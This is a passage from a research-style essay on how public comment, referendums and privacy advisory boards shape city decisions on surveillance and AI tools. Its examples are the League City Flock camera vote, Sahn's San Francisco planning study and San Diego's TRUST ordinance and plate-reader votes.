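The nonbinding ballot question asked whether the police should continue using the cameras. In October, the council pledged to act on the answer. On November 3, 2026, 25,436 people voted against the cameras and 21,673 for them, about 54% to 46%, according to unofficial results reported in *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival, 2026). The count from Harris County, which covers part of the city, was still incomplete. On the same day, voters in York, Maine, approved a ban after residents petitioned for the vote.

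Nobody seems to have published a count of the speakers at League City's earlier meetings. ABC13 Houston's *League City council puts Flock license plate readers on November ballot* (2026) quotes one speaker on each side from the August 11 meeting. Journalists ordinarily balance quotes this way, so the article doesn't show whether the speakers split 5 to 5 or 50 to 1.

The closest substitute is College Station, another Texas city, where the council reviewed its Flock cameras on July 23, 2026. Killian (2026), the city's communications director, counted 11 speakers against the cameras and 4 in favor (73% opposed). If College Station's residents were divided like League City's voters, opponents were about 2.3 times as likely to speak as supporters. The meeting would then have exaggerated the majority without reversing it, a much smaller distortion than at the Massachusetts housing meetings.

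But 15 people is a small sample. If 54% of the city opposed the cameras and both sides were equally likely to speak, at least 11 of 15 speakers would oppose them about one time in ten. Two of the opponents also spoke for groups. The police had already presented their success stories to the council, so supporters may have felt less need to come.

### What polls say about the cameras

National polls taken as the controversy grew are broadly consistent with the League City result. *The public has an opinion on ALPR cameras*, a National Policing Institute survey of 1,435 adults, found that 54.4% opposed police use of plate readers in their community, 34.6% supported it and 11% were undecided. A YouGov survey of 20,000 people found 46% opposed and 38% in favor, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*. *What the Flock?* (2026),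 from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found majority opposition and that 61% of Americans had heard about the cameras.

| Measure | Against | For | Against, among those who took a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speakers in College Station | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| National Policing Institute poll | 54.4% | 34.6% | 61% |
| YouGov poll | 46% | 38% | 55% |
| Voters in League City | 25,436 | 21,673 | 54% |

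In a survey by the camera maker Hanwha Vision, 77.9% of 1,000 adults supported license plate readers, Winona Radio reports. But nearly half of those supporters wanted strict rules and oversight, so unconditional support was a little over 40%, close to the YouGov figure. The apparent conflict between the polls may come mainly from how they count people who would accept the cameras under tight rules.

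The National Policing Institute's own survey similarly found that 54% of respondents opposed plate readers but nearly 60% wanted to keep existing programs, and many said safeguards would make them more supportive, according to Police1's *Survey*. People who would keep the cameras but restrict them may decide the issue, yet a hearing doesn't identify them when the city clerk divides speakers into "for" and "against." The League City ballot didn't either. Long had said that if the cameras survived, the city would consider new privacy rules and a citizens' committee to check how officers used the data, but the ballot question mentioned neither.

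Opinion can also change faster than the group of regular speakers. A year before its latest survey, YouGov found a majority in favor of the cameras. If 11 people had spoken against the cameras then and 4 in favor, they would probably have given the council the wrong idea of what most people wanted. A year later, the 11 opponents would have been on the popular side without having changed their minds.

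The referendum measures public opinion better than a hearing does, but it is still imperfect. About 47,000 people voted on the question in a city of 120,000, and midterm voters are not representative of all residents. Cities mostly hold these votes after a dispute has started, so residents of League City and York may oppose the cameras more than residents of cities where nobody asked for a referendum.

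### Should people who care more count for more?

The arithmetic so far counts opponents' greater likelihood of speaking as a distortion, but one could argue that it is information about how much they care. Suppose opponents in Alder Creek speak ten times as often as supporters because they care ten times as much. Counting each opponent ten times and each supporter once gives 200,000 to 30,000, or 87% opposed, the same split as at the hearing. On this view, the council learned something that a poll would have missed, that the majority is only mildly in favor while the minority is strongly opposed.

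There is a good case for considering how much a decision affects each person. A resident who thinks license plate cameras are probably fine loses little if the council removes them, while someone whom officers have stopped because of a misread plate has a lot at stake. A simple majority vote gives both equal weight.

Attendance is a poor measure of how much people care. In Martin and Venugopal's model, a person attends when the expected benefit, plus the satisfaction of being heard, exceeds the burden of going. A retired homeowner with a free evening may go over a minor annoyance, while a nurse on the night shift may stay home even though the issue could change her life. Because the burden varies from person to person, the speaking ratio reflects free time as well as strength of feeling. The surplus of speakers aged 65 to 75 in California suggests that free time matters quite a lot.

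The people most affected may also be on both sides. In Alder Creek, the families most worried about shootings may live on the same street as the young men most likely to face an armed officer after a false alarm. The council can't decide how to vote by giving extra weight to those directly affected unless it knows what both groups want, and neither group is especially likely to be at the meeting.

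Cameras on public roads affect people who live outside the city limits. In Bandera, Texas, residents packed a council meeting about a Flock contract, and council member Lynn Palmer pointed out that many of them lived outside the city, according to the Bandera Bulletin's *Council delays Flock camera vote after tense meeting*. That objection is fair if speakers are supposed to represent the city's voters and taxpayers, but much weaker if they are there because the cameras photograph them, since the system records county residents' cars too.

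A council that ignored the speakers would still have a biased view of public opinion, based on its members' own views and those of people they know. Rolheiser and Saiz cite a 1980 study of public meetings in the UK in which the speakers' views did not match those of the average citizen, but elected politicians' views were skewed as well. At three environmental meetings in Wisconsin, by contrast, participants were older and better educated than the public, but their average opinion was close to the public's. In Hillsborough County, Florida, people who attended meetings about federal grants favored more redistribution than citizens at large. The bias in opinions varies much more from subject to subject than the bias in age or education does.

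### From housing to AI

Most research on speakers' opinions concerns housing, so its findings may not all apply to AI. The age gap probably carries over, since it appears in nearly every California city and across many kinds of meeting. The overwhelming opposition to new housing may not, because many people who would benefit from a new apartment building don't live in town yet and have no reason to attend the hearing, while neighbors who expect more traffic do. With license plate readers, both the person whose stolen car the police might recover and the person who dislikes having her movements recorded already live in town.

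Data centers are more like housing, because their benefits, such as tax revenue, are spread thinly over many residents. In California, meetings with more land use and zoning items on the agenda drew more speakers. If the Massachusetts pattern holds, comments at a data center hearing will overstate local opposition more than comments at a hearing about police software.

Even in land use, however, measured opposition at hearings depends on who counts as the public. Martin and Venugopal had a language model rate 96,604 California comments on land use from -1 (clearly against development) to 1 (clearly in favor). The average was 0.14, slightly in favor, whereas the Massachusetts speakers were mostly opposed. One likely reason is that the California data include developers and their representatives among the public speakers. Counting a vendor's regional manager as a member of the public would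 create the same problem in a tally of speakers on an AI contract.

Police software seems to attract somewhat different speakers than housing does. In California, agendas with a larger share of public safety items did not draw significantly more speakers, but those speakers were slightly less likely to own homes. Agendas with more social equity items drew speakers who were younger, less white and more often female. A license plate reader contract that residents see as a civil rights issue might therefore attract a more diverse group than a condominium plan. Einstein and colleagues similarly suggested that policing and education might be easier to organize around than housing.

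For a school chatbot or a tool that summarizes building permits, the more likely problem is that almost nobody comes. When few people speak, a single organized group can change the apparent balance of opinion without changing anyone's mind. In the Alder Creek hearing with 40 opponents and 6 supporters, a police union that brought 20 members to speak in favor would reduce opponents from 87% of speakers to 61%. If it brought 35, opponents would be a minority.

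## Does testimony change what officials decide?

Council members say they seldom change a vote because of public testimony. But the political scientist Alexander Sahn compared about 42,500 comments with two decades of planning decisions in San Francisco and found that proposals with more supporters were approved more often, while those with more opponents were delayed or refused more often. The speakers may have caused some of that, or they may have turned up mostly for proposals that officials already doubted.

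### How speaking could influence a decision

A speaker could influence Alder Creek's vote on the gun-detection software in at least five ways, and each would leave different traces.

| How testimony could work | In Alder Creek | What one would expect to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New information | An engineer brings records of the software mistaking umbrellas for rifles | One informed speaker matters more than many who repeat each other, especially on obscure items |
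| A signal about votes | Two members who are up for re-election notice a full room | Numbers matter, especially shortly before an election |
| Delay | The council postpones the vote to look into the complaints | Officials postpone or amend proposals more often than they reject them, and delay hurts most when there is a deadline |
| A story for the press | A reporter quotes a teenager whom officers stopped after a false alarm | The effect comes after the meeting, and may reach other bodies, such as the school board |
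| Coordination | Two strangers who both spoke against the software start a group | More speakers, petitions or candidates later on, even if this vote doesn't change |

There are reasons to doubt that testimony works as an election signal. If Alder Creek has 40,000 registered voters and they speak at the same rate as voters in California, about 40 people would speak each year, too few to decide most elections by themselves. In the Abundance Podcast episode *Alexander Sahn on Exclusionary Zoning*, Sahn pointed out that few people vote in local elections and most know little about the candidates, so the head of a neighborhood group who can sway a couple of hundred votes could matter. But that person would have to remember, perhaps three years later, how a member voted on one project. Sahn called it an open question whether politicians need to worry about this at all.

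In *Public Commenting and Accountability*, Sahn and Simko set out to contact people who had commented at public meetings to learn whether testimony changes what officials decide. They planned to measure how often commenters threaten to withdraw their support, and whether they remember what they asked for and what officials then did. If most commenters have forgotten these things, officials who give in to them out of fear of the next election are probably making a mistake.

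Testimony can also warn officials or companies about a lawsuit. *The Public Meeting Paradox* (Cuttner, Hübert and Montagnes, 2024) models a developer who wants to put up a large building but doesn't know whether any neighbor is angry enough to sue. Suppose there are ten neighbors, and each has a 10% chance of being that angry. The chance that none of them is that angry is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Without a meeting, the developer may propose a small building every time to avoid a lawsuit. If the angriest neighbors reliably come to meetings, she can hold one and build bigger in the 35% of cases where nobody angry enough to sue appears.

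In this model, a meeting full of opponents leads to a compromise, and meetings as a whole lead to more housing, contrary to the usual view. But officials in the model never reject a project, and no supporters attend. Both omissions matter for an AI contract, which a council can vote down. The threat of a lawsuit may also be weaker, since a resident who dislikes software has no zoning limit to sue over. The model is more useful for its general point that a company can learn from a hearing even if officials ignore the testimony. A vendor might discover in Alder Creek that people accept gun detection but hate face matching, and drop the face matching before the vote.

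### Why correlation is not influence

Proposals that people speak against would fail more often even if officials ignored the testimony, so a higher failure rate doesn't show that testimony changes decisions.

Contracts that draw opposition can fail more often even if testimony has no effect, because whatever makes a contract controversial, such as a high price or a vendor with a bad record, both brings out speakers and makes officials hesitate. Suppose a council votes on 1,000 contracts. Of these, 800 are routine and fail 1% of the time, and 200 are controversial and fail 40% of the time, whether or not anyone speaks against them. Opponents speak on 10% of the routine contracts and 90% of the controversial ones, or 260 in all. About 73 of those 260 contracts fail (28%), compared with about 15 of the other 740 (2%). Opposed contracts fail about 14 times as often, although the speakers have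 no effect.

The error can also make testimony look less effective than it is. Residents may see no reason to come when the council already agrees with them, and come in large numbers when it is about to vote against them. Contracts that residents spoke against would then pass more often, and speaking would look useless even if it changed a few votes. The votes also don't reflect changes that officials make beforehand to avoid a fight.

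Testimony's effect on votes is hard to measure because councils rarely vote anything down. In the California recordings that Martin and Venugopal analyzed, 87% of votes were unanimous and only about 1% failed. They suspected that councils were raising the unanimous share by passing bundles of uncontroversial items in a single vote, but counting each bundle as one vote lowered the share only to 85.5%. By comparison, about 10% of recorded votes in the modern Congress have no votes against.

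About half of all the issues in those meetings drew public comment. If comment was equally common on items that came to a vote, speakers could have defeated at most about 2% of the proposals they spoke about, even if they caused every failure. But counting only defeats would miss most of the ways speakers might get some of what they want, because a motion to postpone counts as a vote that passes, and so does a contract approved with new conditions. Some disagreement also seems to come out before the final vote, since votes on procedural motions were less often unanimous (78%) than final votes (88%).

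### Designs that could separate the two

An experiment would be the cleanest solution. A civic group could list the contracts coming up for a vote, pick half of them at random, and recruit people to speak about those. Because the selection is random, a difference in results would be due to the extra speakers. But the experiment would have to be very large if it counted only defeats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the group would need about 2,300 items in each half. A typical city in the California data takes about 150 votes a year, so the experiment would need about 30 cities for a year. Counting postponements and amendments as well would make it more practical, because they are probably more common.

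Researchers could also look for chance events that change how many people speak. If an item comes up at midnight because an earlier one ran long, fewer people will be left to speak, for reasons unrelated to the item's merits. This works only if clerks don't deliberately schedule awkward items last. The end of remote comment in California looks similar, but it changed the number of speakers too little to tell us much about the effect on votes.

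A third approach would be to ask officials privately, before the testimony, how they plan to vote, then compare their answers with their votes. That would catch changes of mind that officials later forget or prefer not to admit, but stating a plan may make them more reluctant to change it.

Finally, researchers could search transcripts for conditions that a speaker proposed before any official did, and check whether they appear in the final motion. This has become much easier since 2023, when LocalView, a collection of meeting transcripts made from YouTube videos, appeared. But so far, transcript research has mostly measured what people say. *What does the public want their local government to hear?* (2025) sorts comments from Michigan meetings by what residents asked for, not by whether they got it. *PUBLICSPEAK* (2025) offers a way to find the public's remarks in a transcript, but covers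 only general comment periods. These are a sensible place to learn what residents worry about, but they exclude remarks made in public hearings, which are the most closely tied to a decision.

### What happened at the San Francisco Planning Commission

Sahn's *Public Comment and Public Policy* is the most direct attempt to link comments with decisions. Sahn studied a planning commission, a body of appointed officials whose work includes ruling on building projects that need special permission because they depart from the zoning. Anyone can speak for or against a project at its hearing. Sahn took each speaker's name and position from the minutes, counted the comments on each side, and compared the counts with the commission's decisions.

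An early version of Sahn's study covered 963 hearings and 9,701 agenda items between 1998 and 2022, according to *Stacking the Deck* (2022), a summary by California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing. The group's summary of the published article, *Unrepresentative Sample* (2024), puts the number of comments at about 42,500. Sahn used public records to find the address, age, gender and ethnicity of roughly half the commenters. On average, they were 21 years older than the median resident, a much larger gap than in the statewide council data. They were also disproportionately white and more likely to own their homes. People who lived near a project were more likely to comment on it and to oppose it, while comments from farther away tended to be favorable or neutral.

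The commission was more likely to approve projects with more favorable comments and more likely to delay or block those with more opposing comments. The podcast's host took the results to mean that opposition matters more than support, but Sahn said it was hard to be certain that either mattered more.

The commission's decisions matched the preferences of white commenters more closely than those of all other racial groups combined. They also matched the preferences of neighborhood and business groups more closely than those of housing and pro-development groups.

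Commissioners may have given white residents and neighborhood groups more weight, but the same pattern would appear if these speakers already shared the commissioners' views, or if experienced groups chose fights they expected to win. A neighborhood group that has bargained with a developer for months may also come to the hearing to support a compromise that the commission would have approved anyway. The comparison by race covers only the half of commenters whom Sahn could identify, and they may differ from the rest.

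Sahn's published article establishes a correlation between comments and decisions, but Sahn does not claim that the comments caused the decisions. On the podcast, Sahn explained why the cause may lie outside the hearing. Large developers in San Francisco hire consultants who know the politics, and they probably talk to likely opponents before they propose anything. Sahn suspects that much of what shapes a project happens at this stage, which no one can measure systematically. By the time of the hearing, most projects are less controversial than the famous cases suggest. The commission more often delays a project, reduces its size or secures some benefit for the area than blocks it.

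That fits delay and bargaining better than it fits speeches changing minds, but it doesn't rule out new information or political pressure as explanations. Sahn suggested that commissioners might pay more attention to a comment they haven't heard before, because they already know what the regulars will say. Planning commissioners don't face voters, but the mayor and the Board of Supervisors, who appoint them, do.

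The commission later voted 4 to 3 to give up some of these hearings and let the planning director approve certain housing projects without public or commission input, according to 48 Hills' *Planning Commission agrees to end public input on many housing developments*. The outlet opposed the change because activists would no longer be able to call out unscrupulous landlords, which is an argument that testimony gives officials information. But the vote split by who had appointed each commissioner, with all of the mayor's appointees voting for the change, which the mayor had proposed, and all of the Board's appointees voting against it.

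### What Austin's council members remembered

The Austin radio station KUT asked the city's council members whether testimony had ever changed their vote. It reached five, and none could think of a time when it had. The council had sat through more than four hours of testimony on paid sick leave and nearly six hours on a police contract.

Council member Jimmy Flannigan said that almost everything speakers say has already reached the council by email or at district meetings. That is a reason to doubt that testimony changes decisions, but if members settle their positions after reading emails and attending neighborhood meetings, residents may well have influenced the outcome before anyone testified. Another member, Greg Casar, said that members do sometimes work things out at the council meeting on smaller, drier items that they haven't discussed with residents beforehand.

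Five interviews are weak evidence about how often testimony changes votes. Politicians may forget, and few would want to admit that a three-minute speech swayed them. The question was also narrow, since a member could add a condition in response to a speaker without changing their vote. Still, if testimony regularly changed votes on major issues, at least one of the five would probably have given an example.

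Casar did remember one speech vividly. In 2016, a university student told the council that her rape kit had gone untested for more than a year. Casar already supported the money to clear the backlog and became more certain after hearing her. The speech didn't change Casar's vote, so it didn't steer that decision. It could have affected how hard Casar would have fought for the money if it had come under threat, but the interview doesn't cover that.

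KUT also spoke to Chenhao Tan, who had studied persuasion at Cornell University. Tan and colleagues analyzed a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Specific examples, personal pronouns and softer language such as "it could be the case" were associated with success. Asked what the point of public comment is, Tan said, "I usually try to avoid that question, to be honest." The advice on wording may be good, but the forum's users volunteered to be persuaded, unlike a council member who has already promised the police union a yes vote.

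### What meetings do besides persuade

Activists in Austin valued testimony for other reasons. Two told KUT that they had met allies by hearing them speak. Heyden Black Walker, an urban planner who often testified about street safety, had never seen a council member change a vote during a meeting. But over several years, Walker had watched one member, Ann Kitchen, grow more comfortable advocating for safer streets, and Kitchen agreed with that description. Walker's testimony plausibly influenced Kitchen over time, but Kitchen also served on transportation committees throughout and might have moved in the same direction without Walker.

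In *Public Meetings and the Democratic Process*, Adams (2004) studied city council and school board meetings in Santa Ana, California. Adams accepts the common complaint that meetings are bad places for discussion and rarely persuade an official to change a vote. The study's central argument is that meetings are still useful to residents, who use them to inform officials, influence public opinion, attract reporters, put subjects on future agendas, delay decisions and reach each other. On this view, meetings are a tool for citizens in a longer campaign and work best alongside formats such as citizen panels, which allow real discussion but cannot make anyone act on their conclusions.

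Setting the agenda may be the most important of these functions for AI tools that a city already uses. Because of the agenda limit, the most an opponent of Alder Creek's plate readers can win at one meeting is a vote at a later one. A researcher who counted only the first meeting's votes would conclude that the comment achieved nothing. The weakness of Adams's argument is that it is hard to disprove. If testimony can work through the press, a future agenda or a friendship formed in the hallway, then a lost vote is never evidence against the argument, and someone has to follow the issue for months or years to find out whether the testimony had any effect.

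Letting people speak may also change how residents see officials. In *Does the Meeting Style Matter?*, Collins (2021) ran a survey experiment with about 2,000 people, including extra respondents from minority groups and low-income households. Each watched a short clip of a real school board meeting with no public comment, with public comment, or with public comment and responses from the board. People who saw either version with public speakers tended to trust school boards more, and were more willing to attend a meeting, than those who saw the version without.

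Collins later found five errors in the analysis and published a correction. The main results held, but the evidence for a difference in trust across the three versions was fairly weak (p = 0.045). A board that responded was no longer clearly better than one that only let people talk. Among people who had never been to a meeting, the differences in willingness to attend could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.394).

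The experiment measured viewers' attitudes, not officials' decisions, so it can't show that testimony changes what officials decide. If anything, it gives officials a reason to hold comment periods even when they intend to ignore the comments, since people may come away more trusting whatever the board decides. That trust might not last once the speakers learn that they lost, and an experiment using a short video clip can't test whether it does.

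### Do cities follow their residents anyway?

A city could do what most residents want even if nobody ever came to a meeting, because officials want to be re-elected and people sometimes move to cities that suit them.

In *Representation in Municipal Government*, Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2014) compared residents' political views with local policy in more than 1,600 U.S. cities and towns. They combined seven large surveys to place over 275,000 people on a single liberal-to-conservative scale, then used census data to estimate each city's average position. Cities with more liberal residents had more liberal policies. After adjusting for other differences between cities, they found that the most liberal cities spent more than twice as much per person as the most conservative ones and had less regressive taxes.

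The researchers also compared cities with different political systems. Electing a mayor instead of hiring a city manager made little consistent difference to how closely policy followed opinion. The same was true of partisan elections, term limits, citywide council seats and letting voters propose laws. The researchers didn't study comment periods. The length of a comment period might matter even less than these larger rules, but the way a city makes one decision could still matter a lot even when its overall budget follows public opinion.

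Policy can be responsive in this sense and still give residents far more or far less than they want. If one city wants 5 cameras and gets 50, while another wants 10 and gets 100, policy follows opinion perfectly across the two cities, but each has ten times as many cameras as its residents want.

Later work mostly supports the link between opinion and spending. *Pushing the City Limits*, which covers more than 2,000 midsize cities, reports that cities spend more on a range of services as they become more Democratic. The officials' own party seems to matter less. *Local Partisan Polarization* (2026) reviews a series of studies that found partisanship had modest effects on local policy, or none in some areas.

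We can learn rather little about a single contract from this evidence. In *Representation in Municipal Government*, a 2026 research note that shares its main title with the 2014 paper, Elwell and Hamel object that the evidence for cities' responsiveness comes largely from spending totals, which miss the small decisions that make up most of local government. They look instead at whether changes in local opinion affect cities' LGBTQ+ policies. A plate reader contract barely shows up in a city budget, and judging by the mix of people on each side in League City, it may not fit on a liberal-conservative scale either.

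### What to expect when officials have no fixed view

Most of the evidence so far concerns subjects that officials have had years to form opinions about, such as housing and policing. Many AI purchases are closer to the small, dry items on which Austin's council members said they were more open. For example, a council member may never have thought about how long a chatbot company keeps children's messages.

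Whether testimony changes a vote can depend on how confident the member already was. Suppose one Alder Creek member thinks it is 95% likely that the gun-detection software is a good purchase, which is odds of 19 to 1. In three minutes of testimony, an engineer presents test records of a kind that would be three times as likely to exist if the software were a bad purchase. The odds fall to 19 to 3, or 86%, and the member still votes yes. A colleague who started at 60% (3 to 2) drops to 3 to 6, or 33%, and votes no. Ten more speakers describing the same records would add almost nothing, unless the members also consider how many people oppose the purchase.

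An undecided member is just as open to the police chief and the vendor as to public commenters, and the chief and vendor usually speak first, speak longer, and show slides. If members hear only their success stories, the undecided ones will probably approve the contract. So testimony probably matters most when someone outside the department knows something specific about the product, such as how it performed in a nearby city.

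Testimony probably loses this influence once a technology becomes a national controversy, because officials arrive with positions, as Austin's did on their most contested votes. License plate readers have largely reached that stage, while school chatbots and permit software mostly have not. Unfortunately, hardly anyone comes to speak about the decisions a speaker could influence most. An organized group that sends three well-prepared people to an obscure vote may have more influence than 200 people at a famous one, whether or not the three represent anybody else.

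Even then, outright defeats should be rare. In the California data, one member switching sides would have tied or changed the result in only about 4% of votes on public safety, compared with about 7% on land use. Persuading one member will usually lead to a condition, a request for more information or a postponement. A postponement keeps Alder Creek's new gun-detection software switched off, but it doesn't help residents who want the existing plate readers removed unless that contract is about to expire.

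## Do advisory boards change what agencies do?

Advisory boards have often changed the rules for surveillance tools but rarely stopped their use. In the clearest example, San Diego's privacy board objected to police license plate readers three times, and the city council sided with the police each time. The council ended use of the readers in November 2026, after reports that police had used them to track one of their own officers and a victim of domestic violence.

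### How a surveillance ordinance works

San Diego's council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in 2022 and rewrote much of it in *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024). If Alder Creek copied the current version, its gun-detection software would go through six steps.

| Step | What the ordinance requires | In Alder Creek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Community meetings | Staff hold at least one in every council district where they will use the tool, and also take written comments | A resident asks how often the software mistakes other objects for guns |
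| Impact report | Staff describe the costs, the risks to civil rights, the alternatives and other cities' experience, and list every comment with their response | Police have to include the umbrella errors, if they know of them |
| Use policy | Staff write enforceable rules on who may see the data, who may receive it and how long the city keeps it | The vendor deletes video after 30 days |
| Board review | The board has 90 days to recommend approval, recommend changes, object or take no position | The board objects to face matching |
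| Council vote | The council may approve only if it makes three findings about benefits, rights and alternatives | The council approves, with or without face matching |
| Annual report | Staff report by February 1 on use, data sharing, complaints and violations, and the board advises whether to continue, change or stop | The software comes up again every year |

The three findings are that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposed use will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. These are judgments, and a council majority that wants a tool can usually make them.

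The ordinance closes several of the gaps that let AI tools avoid a vote. It covers donated and free tools, so Alder Creek's 90-day pilot would need the council's approval. Staff also have to report software updates that expanded what a tool can do. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) tells departments to ask the vendor if they don't know of any updates. The City of Palo Alto's *Surveillance and Privacy Protection Ordinance* (2018) requires the council to approve contracts of "any amount" for new surveillance technology.

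The annual report also solves much of the problem that the agenda limit creates. The ordinance requires a vote on tools already in use, so opponents don't have to persuade anyone to schedule one. If a tool predates the law and the council has not authorized it within four meetings of first considering it, the city has to stop using it.

San Francisco's city code, hosted by American Legal Publishing, lets police start using a new tool and submit a policy within a year. They may then keep using the tool unless the Board of Supervisors adopts an ordinance disapproving the policy. Both cities have a surveillance ordinance, but in San Francisco police can keep using a tool if the board is too divided or busy to act.

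Residents can also enforce San Diego's ordinance in court. A person the city surveils in material violation of the ordinance can sue for at least $1,000, but must first give the city 30 days to fix the problem. The ordinance caps the legal fees a winner can recover at $15,000, which may not cover much of a lawsuit against a city.

### What the board cannot do

San Diego's ordinance created its board as an advisory body of nine unpaid members, according to the city. The board cannot approve or refuse a tool. The council has to consider its advice before voting, but does not have to explain why it disagrees. If the board gives no advice within 90 days, staff may go to the council without it, so the board cannot delay a decision for long.

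City staff, not the board, decide what counts as surveillance technology. The ordinance exempts 17 categories of tools, such as payroll systems and fixed cameras that protect city buildings. One exemption covers software that police use to analyze data from surveillance tools that are already approved or exempt.

Police relied on that exemption in December 2025, when they signed a contract for Flock Nova, a product that combines data from license plate readers, 911 calls and police records. The first year was free, and the price after that was $230,000 a year. The board learned of the contract only when a reporter shared it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Police said they had never activated Nova and no longer planned to.

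Tim Blood, who chairs San Diego's privacy board, told Axios, "If something is exempt it never gets to us." He did not dispute the decision on Nova, but he wanted the board to discuss close calls with the city attorney's office before the city signs (Axios, *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight*, 2026). An advisory board in Alder Creek would have the same weakness. It could spend three months reviewing the gun-detection software and never hear about a second product that searches the same video.

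### The streetlights that led to the ordinance

About a decade ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on cameras and sensors in its streetlights. The city's Sustainability Department proposed them as a way to track traffic and parking. Police took well over a year to realize that some 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, and began using the footage to solve crimes in 2018. This history comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA) reposted. PANA works with immigrants and refugees and belongs to the TRUST SD Coalition, the alliance of civil rights and privacy groups that formed to oppose the cameras.

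In January 2020, San Diego's Sustainability Department asked a council committee to adopt a policy covering only the streetlight data. The committee unanimously rejected it and asked for a law on surveillance technology in general. Committee members and public speakers had said something broader was needed, according to the San Diego City Attorney's *Preliminary Analysis of Draft Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020). The mayor then ordered the streetlight cameras off. In November 2020, the council unanimously backed the ordinance and a privacy board. The board was the second of its kind after Oakland's, according to Wray's *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances* (2020).

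This was the public's largest success until 2026, and it happened before the board existed. It is hard to say whether the speakers persuaded the committee, since some members shared their concerns. Without the protests, though, there would probably have been no proposal to reject.

The public had less influence over the details of the law. When an amended version came to the council in July 2022, more than 50 people spoke, and the vast majority wanted the council to drop the amendments and close any loophole for police. The council passed the amended version, according to Times of San Diego (2022). A year later it extended the deadline for reviewing existing tools from 2023 to 2026. The city had more than 300 such tools, and none had completed review, according to Wray's *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years* (2023). The 2024 amendments then exempted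 databases and some security cameras from public review, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026).

### The board's first advice on plate readers

In 2023, San Diego police proposed a new network of streetlight cameras, this time with Flock license plate readers. The board recommended that the council reject the proposals as written because police had not provided information the ordinance required. Two members who had drafted an opinion in favor of the police did not attend, according to OB Rag (2023). The council voted 6 to 3 to approve the plate readers that year, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025).

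Almost immediately, outside agencies breached the system, accessing the plate data without authorization nearly 13,000 times from December 29, 2023 to January 17, 2024, Tamrat reports. The mayor blamed a configuration error. Police left the episode out of their annual surveillance report for 2024, called the omission an oversight and promised a corrected report, according to Times of San Diego (2025). A basic weakness of annual review is that the board depends on the police to report their own failures.

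The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board was still fairly mild in April 2025. In its *San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025), it advised the council to approve the report with changes and complained that police had few consistent measures of whether their tools worked.

### How the advice hardened in November 2025

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's next memo on the plate readers, *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), exists in two versions, both dated November 5. The earlier one recommended that the council approve continued use if police made four changes. The final version recommended that the council "cease the use" until police made those changes, and added that Flock and the police were not complying with the ordinance.

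The board wanted Flock to state in writing that it had followed the city's policy, shared no data beyond what police had already reported and suffered no breaches. It also wanted someone qualified to review Flock's security audits, a written division of duties between the police and the city's technology department, and a full summary of residents' complaints with a response to each concern. The board found that the police had not properly responded to residents, although the ordinance required it and a reply is the smallest outcome above "no effect" on the scale.

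The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2025) for that night suggest why the wording changed. The board amended the memo after "significant discussion", and none of the nine comments listed favored the plate readers. One speaker said it was no time to "wordsmith the policies" and asked for an emergency suspension. A guest from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained that Flock's system shares data by default. Comparing a draft with the final version is one of the better ways to detect steering. Here the facts and the four changes stayed the same while the recommendation moved toward what the speakers wanted, though members may also have persuaded each other.

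But the speakers had changed only the board's advice. That same night, the board unanimously recommended approving the police department's revised use policy, subject to more changes. A council member who wanted to keep the cameras could cite that conditional support.

### The council keeps the cameras

A week later, on November 12, the council's Public Safety Committee heard more than two hours of comment and debate, then voted 4–0 to reauthorize 54 police technologies, including the plate readers (Bremer, 2025, *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police*).

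The full council considered the matter on December 9, in nearly six hours of comment and discussion. According to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology*, hundreds of people spoke, mostly against the plate readers, though Axios put the number at more than 100. The council approved 52 of the technologies unanimously, the streetlight cameras by 6–2 and the plate readers by 5–3.

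The vote covered the rules for using the technology, not the contract with Flock, 10News reports. A no vote would still have mattered because the council, when it adopted its budget, had made continued use of the plate readers depend on approval of the annual report, according to *City Council to Hold Annual Review* (2025) in the city publication Inside San Diego.

The board got some of what it wanted. Police agreed to "accept or consider" most of its recommendations, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*. Police Chief Scott Wahl told the council that the department had expanded auditing, improved public reporting and tightened its rules on sharing data, and that these changes "were not symbolic", Times of San Diego reports. The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report 2025* (2026) credits work with the board for the stronger policy.

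This case belongs under "conditions attached", with some doubts. Considering a recommendation commits the police to very little. Police also had reason to credit the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, because a policy looks better if a privacy board helped write it. Some of the auditing may have been a response to the breach, as the mayor's account suggests. Still, in its memo on the use policy, the board acknowledged "substantial improvements" in the draft police submitted. Much of its influence therefore seems to have come from months of exchanging drafts, before it lost the public votes.

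The changes did not satisfy the board for long. On April 30, 2026, it unanimously accepted 53 of the 54 police technologies and rejected the plate readers until police "fully" addressed its recommendations. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026) list 38 public comments, none of which defends the plate readers. Several speakers told the board not to be a rubber stamp. Less than two months later, a majority of the council voted to continue the Flock contract.

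### From 5–3 to 7–0

Three council members who had voted for the plate readers in December 2025 changed sides in the fall of 2026. On October 13, Stephen Whitburn announced that he wanted to end the contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). He said residents feared that the federal government was using the cameras for its immigration crackdown. On October 21, Kent Lee joined a 4–0 budget committee vote to stop using the readers, citing civil rights and the city's limited money (*With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock*, 2026, a Union-Tribune story reposted by PANA).

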